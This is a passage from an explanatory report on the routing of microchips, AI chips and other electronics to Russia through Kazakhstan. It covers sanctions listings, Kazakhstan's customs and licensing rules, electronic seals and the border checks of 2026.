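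KBR's machines are for making electronics, so they could help Russia produce more of its own. Belarus Files (2025) reports that suppliers also routed high-purity hydrogen chloride, a chemical used to make chips, through Poland, Turkey and Kazakhstan to the Belarusian chipmaker Integral. Integral sold Russia more than $130 million of microchips between March 2022 and June 2024, and Russian Iskander and Kalibr missiles contain its parts. The national figures for chip exports from Kazakhstan to Russia would include neither the machines nor the chemicals.

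### What the sanctions listings add

Governments have sanctioned some of these companies. A sanctions listing is an official accusation, usually with a short statement of reasons. It may draw on intelligence that journalists cannot see, but the government doesn't have to publish its evidence or prove its case in court first.

The United States sanctioned KBR in June 2024, four months after the journalists published. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says KBR made hundreds of shipments to Fabcenter and to three companies in the Ostec Group, a Russian military contractor that serves makers of missiles and aerial bombs. The United States had sanctioned Ostec companies and their main European suppliers in May 2022. Fabcenter, whose director had worked for Ostec for more than a decade, then replaced Ostec as a major recipient of goods. KBR's co-founder had long worked for the owner of one of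 Ostec's previous top suppliers. The same people therefore appear to have rebuilt the supply line within months, using new companies to ship and receive the goods.

The Treasury's account supports the journalists' findings and adds the link to Ostec's former supplier. It is not fully independent of their work, since officials may have read the investigation and used the same customs data.

The EU listed KBR in July 2026, more than two years after the United States did. At the same time, it listed a second Kazakh company, TauKZ, which Britain had sanctioned in November 2024. The Times of Central Asia's *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (2026) explains that the EU measure tightens export controls on the companies but does not automatically freeze their assets. EU firms may sell them sensitive goods only in narrowly defined circumstances.

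The EU stated its grounds for 51 companies together. *21st package of sanctions*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), cites their support for Russia's "military and industrial complex". The Council added that the companies outside the EU had helped evade export restrictions, including those on microelectronics, machine tools and semiconductor equipment. The Treasury and the journalists give more detail about KBR. The EU's grounds do not specify which goods TauKZ handled, how much it sold or to whom, so its listing is much weaker evidence about the chip trade.

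According to the European Commission, 27 of the 51 companies were outside Russia. Fourteen were in China (including Hong Kong), four in Turkey, three in Kyrgyzstan and two in Kazakhstan. This fits the trade data, in which Kazakhstan is one of the smaller routes. But the number of companies listed is a poor measure of trade volume, because it depends on what officials can prove and whom they choose to pressure.

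### Optical fibre and the man from Chelyabinsk

Customs records that name a Kazakh importer don't always show goods passing through Kazakhstan. In 2026 The Insider's *Kazakh citizen was Russia’s top importer of fiber-optic cable and winding equipment* reported on Yermek Suyundukov, a sole trader who imported 120 tonnes of optical fibre into Russia between January and March 2025. Russian forces steer some drones through a long fibre that unwinds in flight, which makes them immune to radio jamming. A spool weighs about two kilograms, so 120 tonnes would be enough for about 60,000 drones. In the same three months he imported 140,000 lithium-ion batteries and 50,000 electric motors suitable for drones.

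The Insider says Suyundukov appears to hold both Russian and Kazakh citizenship and to live in Chelyabinsk, a Russian city near the Kazakh border. He did not reply to The Insider. Almost all of Russia's imported fibre came from two Chinese companies, and his was to be delivered to an address near St Petersburg. None of the shipments is shown to have passed through Kazakhstan. Radio Azattyk's *Гражданин Казахстана или номинал* ("Citizen of Kazakhstan or nominee") raises the possibility that someone else was behind the business. The case is good evidence that Chinese companies supply Russia's drone makers, but it provides little evidence about Kazakhstan as a route.

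### Nvidia chips in Russia

The chips in the cases above are mostly small, cheap parts that control a radio or a motor. The trade in advanced AI chips is separate. Those chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are used in servers to train or run large AI models.

Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to customs data analysed by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, a December 2026 account of the investigation, says most of the products were on US or EU sanctions lists. More than 300 intermediaries, rather than Nvidia itself, sold the products to Russia, and most made only one delivery. About 80 of them are now under US or EU sanctions, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026), but sanctions do little to stop a company that makes only one sale.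 Nvidia did not answer Yle's questions about how its chips keep reaching Russia.

Most of the intermediaries are in China. The press accounts also list some in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, Turkey and Finland, but none in Kazakhstan. Its absence is weak evidence that no Nvidia products came through Kazakhstan, because the accounts list only some of the 300 companies and customs data are least complete for trade inside the customs union.

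Mayak, in St Petersburg, is the only Russian buyer described in detail. A Finnish company, Luminor, supplied it with Nvidia chips at least once, and another, Finnlife, handled the logistics for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of breaking sanctions, which he denies, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026). Finnlife's owner says its cargo was not on sanctions lists and that EU customs officers cleared it. In 2024, the US Treasury described what is probably the same Mayak, with a network of companies in Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and Hong Kong, but didn't mention any in Kazakhstan.

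The €100 million covers all Nvidia products, so we can't work out from it how many AI chips Russia obtained. Nvidia also makes graphics cards for gamers and small computers for robots, and Ukrainian intelligence has found its components in Russian weapons. Even if the whole sum had gone on data-centre chips, at an assumed €30,000 each, it would have bought about 3,300 over more than four years. That is enough for serious research, but very few compared with the number in the largest American data centres.

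None of the investigations described here documents an advanced AI chip reaching Russia through Kazakhstan. The evidence for a route through China is more direct. RBC-Ukraine cites an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel and website about computer hardware, which found that a network of shell companies had shipped Nvidia H100 and H200 data-centre chips to Russia through China.

### Renting computing power in Kazakhstan

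Russian companies may be able to use AI chips without importing them. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a financial group based in Almaty, ordered servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for a planned $2 billion computing hub in Kazakhstan. In November President Tokayev welcomed Sberbank and Yandex, two of Russia's leading AI developers. A Russian decree now lets firms use data centres abroad. A company in Moscow could in principle rent B300s in Kazakhstan over the internet, train a model on them and download the result.

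If someone shipped a B300 to Russia illegally, an inspector could discover it by counting the data centre's servers. If a Russian customer rents a chip there instead, the chip stays in its rack and no customs service records its use. An inspector would have to check the data centre's contracts and payments to find that customer, and a Kazakh or Emirati shell company could sign the contract, just as it could sign for a box of microcontrollers.

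Since September 2024 the United States has banned supplying Russia with cloud services for business-management, design and manufacturing software, but the wording doesn't obviously cover plain computing power for AI. The threat of US sanctions on foreign banks may matter more. In June 2024 the Treasury extended that threat to dealings with Sberbank and other blocked companies, which could deter a Kazakh bank from handling Sberbank's rent.

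A US licence for Freedom's servers that only forbids moving the chips to Russia would leave Russian companies free to rent them, unless other rules prevent it. A licence that also bars Russian customers, and requires the operator to check who is behind each account, would address both the shipment and the rental of chips. There is no documented case of a Russian company renting advanced AI chips in Kazakhstan, but the servers were ordered only in October and the hub is still a plan.

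## What Kazakhstan and Western governments have said and done

Most of the Kazakh traders whom journalists traced were operating in 2022 and 2023, when their government had a sanctions policy but few means of carrying it out. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in June 2022 that Kazakhstan would not violate Western sanctions against Russia, according to commonspace.eu's *Kazakhstan to launch customs monitoring to avoid circumventing Russia sanctions*. The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Screening of Re-Exports to Russia* cites an unnamed senior official who told Eurasianet in March 2023 that Kazakhstan applies no sanctions to its trade with Russia but "will not become a platform" for evading other countries' sanctions.

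Kazakhstan's emphasis has varied with its audience. In Berlin in September 2023, Tokayev told German Chancellor Olaf Scholz that Kazakhstan would "follow the sanctions regime". Three weeks later, his trade ministry said that it had not banned any exports to Russia on account of sanctions. The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Denies Ban on Exports to Russia* (2023) reports both statements. They are consistent if "follow" means only that Kazakhstan won't help anyone evade the sanctions.

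### Visits from Washington and Brussels

When US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Astana in February 2023, Foreign Minister Mukhtar Tleuberdi said Kazakhstan was trying to avoid "any negative effects from the sanctions". He also thanked the Americans for warning his government about cases that might lead to secondary sanctions, which gave it a chance to act first. By then the United States had penalized an Uzbek company for supplying microcircuits to Russia, but no Kazakh company. In March, Kazakh officials announced a new system for tracking goods, though they may have been planning it before Blinken's visit.

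Two more delegations arrived in April. David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, came because trade data suggested that Russia was getting European goods through third countries, according to The Astana Times' *EU Special Envoy for Sanctions Visits Kazakhstan*. A US-British delegation followed, led by Elizabeth Rosenberg of the US Treasury and Matthew Axelrod of the Commerce Department, and warned that violating US export controls could bring secondary sanctions. Weisskopf (2023), in Deutsche Welle's *Kazakhstan: Small businesses profit from Russia sanctions*, quotes Axelrod as saying, "We are not talking about iPhones or washing machines." He wanted Kazakhstan to stop shipments of the computer components that Russia uses in missiles and drones. Kazakhstan could in principle do that and keep most of its trade with Russia.

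After the visit, members of parliament from the Ak Zhol party asked the prime minister to name companies that might be evading sanctions. They cited foreign concern about false transit and a 22-fold rise in electronics exports to Russia. Weisskopf reports no reply from the government.

In November 2023, O'Sullivan reported a fall in sensitive exports and said the EU respected Kazakhstan's decision not to adopt its sanctions. In June 2024 he met Deputy Prime Minister Serik Zhumangarin, according to The Astana Times. He made his fifth visit in March 2026 and again praised Kazakhstan's efforts in an interview with Vlast, *It's a Game of Cat and Mouse* (2026).

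### The tracking system of 1 April 2023

The press described the new system as an online tool that would track all goods entering and leaving Kazakhstan. A government source told the Financial Times that officials would see the whole chain of movements in real time. The law firm Baker McKenzie, however, pointed out that no specific legislation backed the announcement, and that nobody had explained which goods the tool would cover or how customs would monitor them.

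The rules that took effect on 1 April are more modest. They concern the accompanying invoice (SNT), an electronic document that the finance ministry created in 2019, before the war, largely for tax purposes. The ministry revised the rules on 15 March 2023. In its notice, Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee, which runs both tax and customs, presented the revision as a simplification agreed with Atameken, the national business chamber, and did not mention sanctions.

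Finance ministry order No. 1424, which contains the rules, shows what happens to a box of microcontrollers that a company in Almaty imports and resells to Moscow:

1. The box arrives from Germany or China. The importer files a customs declaration but no accompanying invoice, because goods from outside the EAEU need one only if they fall into a few categories, such as fuel and alcohol.
2. The importer may sell the box to another Kazakh company. This sale doesn't require an accompanying invoice either.
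3. The last Kazakh owner sells the box to Moscow. That company must now file an invoice before the goods set off, with a separate one for each vehicle. This duty covers all goods sold to other EAEU members.
4. At the border, a revenue officer marks the invoice to confirm that the truck has crossed. Officers do the same for aircraft, but the rule on marks doesn't mention trains.
5. The box reaches Moscow. The buyer does not have to confirm receipt, because the rules waive confirmation for exports.

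For chips, the invoice therefore records one border crossing rather than the whole supply chain. The revision also reduced tracking inside Kazakhstan by requiring domestic sellers to file invoices for only three categories: petroleum products, alcohol, and goods under an EAEU tracing agreement, which at the time covered refrigerators and freezers. The number of taxpayers required to file fell from 80,000 to 5,000.

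Sellers of those goods must also use the "virtual warehouse", an electronic stock ledger that can connect each sale to an earlier purchase. Exporters of chips to Russia don't have to use it, so Kazakhstan has more complete records of refrigerator sales than of microprocessor sales. Officials can still compare invoices with customs declarations, which should make it easy to find a company that imports 2,598 chips and sends the same number to Moscow that month. There is no public information on how often they do this.

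The rules also exempt passenger cars with a permitted load of up to 2.5 tonnes. In the eastern city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, Weisskopf met traders who were already using cars to carry electronics to Russia. One of them, Sabit, said Russian customers had first wanted motherboards, memory and graphics cards, and now wanted drones. He used country roads through forests and mountains, and said big companies with trucks couldn't avoid the border controls as he did. This is one trader's account from spring 2023, but chips are light enough that a car can carry a valuable load of them.

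### Licences for specific goods

Kazakhstan has stricter rules for "specific goods", its legal term for dual-use goods, military goods and others that it controls for national security. The industry ministry approved the current control list on 9 June 2023. Companies need a licence to import or export anything on the list and a permit to carry it across Kazakhstan in transit, according to the State Revenue Committee's *Regarding compliance with the legislation of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. Moving these goods over the border without these papers can lead to criminal or administrative penalties.

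These rules apply on the Russian border too, where revenue officers may stop vehicles, inspect cargo and demand documents.

The weak point is deciding which goods are on the list. By law, the trader must first compare the product with the list, and can ask the industry ministry for an opinion if the answer is unclear. The list defines goods by technical performance, not customs code, so a cheap microcontroller may need no Kazakh licence even though its code is at the top of the West's common high-priority list. Traders who say they sell legally may therefore often be right, and even a licence system that worked perfectly could let through many of the parts found in Russian weapons.

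In September 2023 the revenue committee connected the two sets of rules. When a company enters a customs code that may cover specific goods, the electronic system flags it for export control, and the company must fill in an extra section of the accompanying invoice. Konsu Group, a business services firm, told clients that they would need an official opinion or a licence to complete the invoice. But under the revenue committee's own notice on these goods, a company with neither document must describe the goods in the extra section but may leave the licence number and dates blank.

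The committee's version is more reliable, since the committee runs the system. Allowing blank fields also makes legal sense, because many goods under a flagged code are not specific goods and need no licence. But an exporter of controlled chips could leave the same fields blank, by mistake or dishonestly, and still obtain a valid invoice. Officers use the flag to decide which trucks to check, and someone then has to open the box and read the part number.

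### The reported ban on 106 goods

On 19 October 2023 Kairat Torebayev, the deputy trade minister, appeared to announce a much simpler control. He told reporters at the Senate that Kazakhstan had restricted exports of 106 kinds of goods with military uses, including drone parts, specialized electronics and microchips. He said their export was "fully restricted" because of Western sanctions, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan restricts exports of 106 types of goods due to Western sanctions*.

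His ministry contradicted him the same day. TASS's *Kazakhstan does not ban export to Russia due to sanctions* quotes its statement that it had not banned any exports to Russia because of sanctions. The ministry said the 106 kinds of goods were on the dual-use list, so companies needed a licence to trade in them. It added that Kazakhstan had controlled such goods for more than twenty years, and that the EAEU treaty leaves export control to each member.

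The ministry's account of the law is more convincing. When Kazakhstan bans an export, it publishes the details. For instance, Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee (2025) describes a six-month ban on exporting certain wood products and lists the customs codes and the articles of Kazakh and EAEU law that allow it. Torebayev gave no legal basis for a ban on the 106 goods. He may have been describing what happened in practice, because a licence requirement works like a ban if officials refuse every application to export to Russia. But the government has given no figures for applications or refusals.

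Despite the denial, the International Trade Administration still tells American exporters that Kazakhstan banned the 106 categories. The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Says Blocked Export of 106 Military Goods to Russia* (2023) is also online at a 2025 web address, which makes it look like a report of a newer ban.

### Electronic seals

In 2026 Kazakhstan began using navigation seals, electronic locks that let officials track a truck or rail wagon. The EAEU members signed an agreement on the seals in April 2021, before the invasion, and Kazakhstan ratified it in March 2023. *Navigation Seals in the EAEU* (2026), from Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee, says the seals should help stop false transit, false exports, smuggling and tax evasion.

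The first stage began on 11 February 2026 and covers electronics in transit by road. The second, due 180 days later, in August, adds electronics in transit by rail. If a driver with papers for Almaty unloads in Russia, the seal should show where he stopped and opened the doors. But a truck coming from Europe enters the customs union through Russia or Belarus, so the Kazakh authorities depend on those countries to fit the seal and respond to its alarm.

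The seals do much less to prevent re-export. For ordinary trade between EAEU members, the schedule covers only alcohol, tobacco and "sanctioned goods". The committee doesn't define "sanctioned goods", but since Russia signed the agreement, the term probably refers to Russia's own embargo on Western food rather than to Western sanctions on chips. Chips that have cleared customs in Almaty can therefore probably travel to Moscow without a seal.

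### Why the EU chose Kyrgyzstan

The EU used its anti-circumvention tool against Kyrgyzstan in April 2026, but not against Kazakhstan. The European Commission had called the tool a "last resort measure", according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

The ban on Kyrgyzstan is narrow. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) lists only two customs codes, and neither covers microchips.

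O'Sullivan had explained the different treatment in Bishkek that February. According to 24.kg's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*, he said that Kazakhstan had taken "significant measures" against the transit of military goods, and that the EU based its decisions on trade flows, not on favouring one country over another. According to an internal Commission document reported by the Financial Times, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU had grown by almost 800% since the war began, and its exports of them to Russia by 1,200%. Kyrgyzstan had not taken sufficient measures despite repeated requests, according to the same document.

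The EU has not published the same comparison for Kazakhstan, so outsiders can't check how much the two countries differed. Kazakhstan also has the larger economy and is an important oil exporter, which may have made the EU more reluctant to punish it. Still, the explanation fits the fall in Kazakhstan's high-priority trade that O'Sullivan had reported by 2024.

The same package of sanctions listed Kazakhstan-based suppliers of military or dual-use goods, according to EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs. In July the EU added KBR-Technologies and TauKZ. It was evidently satisfied enough with Kazakhstan's government to spare the country as a whole, but not enough to leave all enforcement to it.

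### Refusals, prosecutions and the checks of 2026

Kazakhstan has the legal power to stop controlled chips, but little public evidence shows how often it does. The revenue committee counts some of the shipments it blocks. One of its tallies includes two attempts to export 43 tonnes of coal, five to import 93 tonnes of wheat and one to export 1.2 tonnes of fish, along with the regions where officers caught them. The official notices on export control and the press reports on the 2026 checks give no similar count for chips, and they name no trader whom Kazakhstan has prosecuted for selling chips to Russia. KBR-Technologies, which journalists had exposed in early 2024, was still trading that year.

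The best evidence that Kazakhstan has enforced its controls comes from hauliers' complaints. In a report by the St Petersburg business paper Delovoy Peterburg, summarized by the Kyrgyz news site K-News (2026), the head of a Russian logistics group, Vladlen Zolotaryov, says that after April 2023 Kazakhstan inspected more cargo and blocked some goods on the road from China to Russia. Traders then turned to Kyrgyzstan, he says, where they cleared the goods through customs and gave them Kyrgyz papers, which made them harder for Kazakh officers to stop. His account suggests that the 2023 controls worked well enough to push some of the trade into Kyrgyzstan.

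But Kyrgyzstan has no border with Russia, and trucks from there still have to cross Kazakhstan. In April 2026, Kazakh and Russian authorities tightened their checks on this traffic. In May, trucks that needed permits stopped moving, and companies waited between ten days and three months for an answer. Kazakh companies could apply online for an export permit, which took 15 working days, while foreign companies had to apply on paper for a transit permit. Several ministries issued different permits, and there was no single list of the goods that needed them, so some Russian firms learned of the requirement only when their trucks reached the border.

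The checks spread over the summer to the Chinese border. Officers there and on the Kyrgyz border looked closely at electronics, machinery, drones, car parts and anything priced suspiciously low, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Bound Imports Stalled in Kazakhstan as Border Checks Tighten* (2026). They often asked for extra documents and took samples from cargo bound for Russia or Belarus. A logistics specialist said delays could reach three months and that microchips and machine tools were "almost always turned back". He linked the crackdown to dual-use electronics brought through Kyrgyzstan under false transit declarations.

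This is the strongest statement about chips in the public record, but it comes from one unnamed person who gave no numbers. There is better evidence for the wider disruption. Importers, freight forwarders and carriers all describe it, and several carriers stopped sending trucks through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan between 28 and 30 October.

The delay also affected legal cargo, and part of it was unrelated to sanctions. A fuller version of the same report, Charter'97's *Goods Shipments To Russia Via Kazakhstan Have Slowed Sharply* (2026), quotes a freight company employee who says that officers were looking for smuggled goods and unpaid duties. In mid-October, traffic moved from the Nur Zholy crossing, which had handled about 500 trucks a day, to Khorgos, which can handle no more than 100. Officers were also weighing nearly every truck bound for Russia or Belarus as part of a separate campaign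 against overloading.

A trader whose chips are refused at the Chinese or Kyrgyz border also keeps them, and can fly them to Almaty or send them straight from China to Russia. By truck, the direct route costs 10–15% more than the $12,000–13,000 that carriers charged in October to go through Kazakhstan. That adds less than $2,000, which is small compared with the value of a load of chips. But the logistics specialist said that many dual-use goods were harder to move that way because Chinese manufacturers did not want to ship them directly to Russia.
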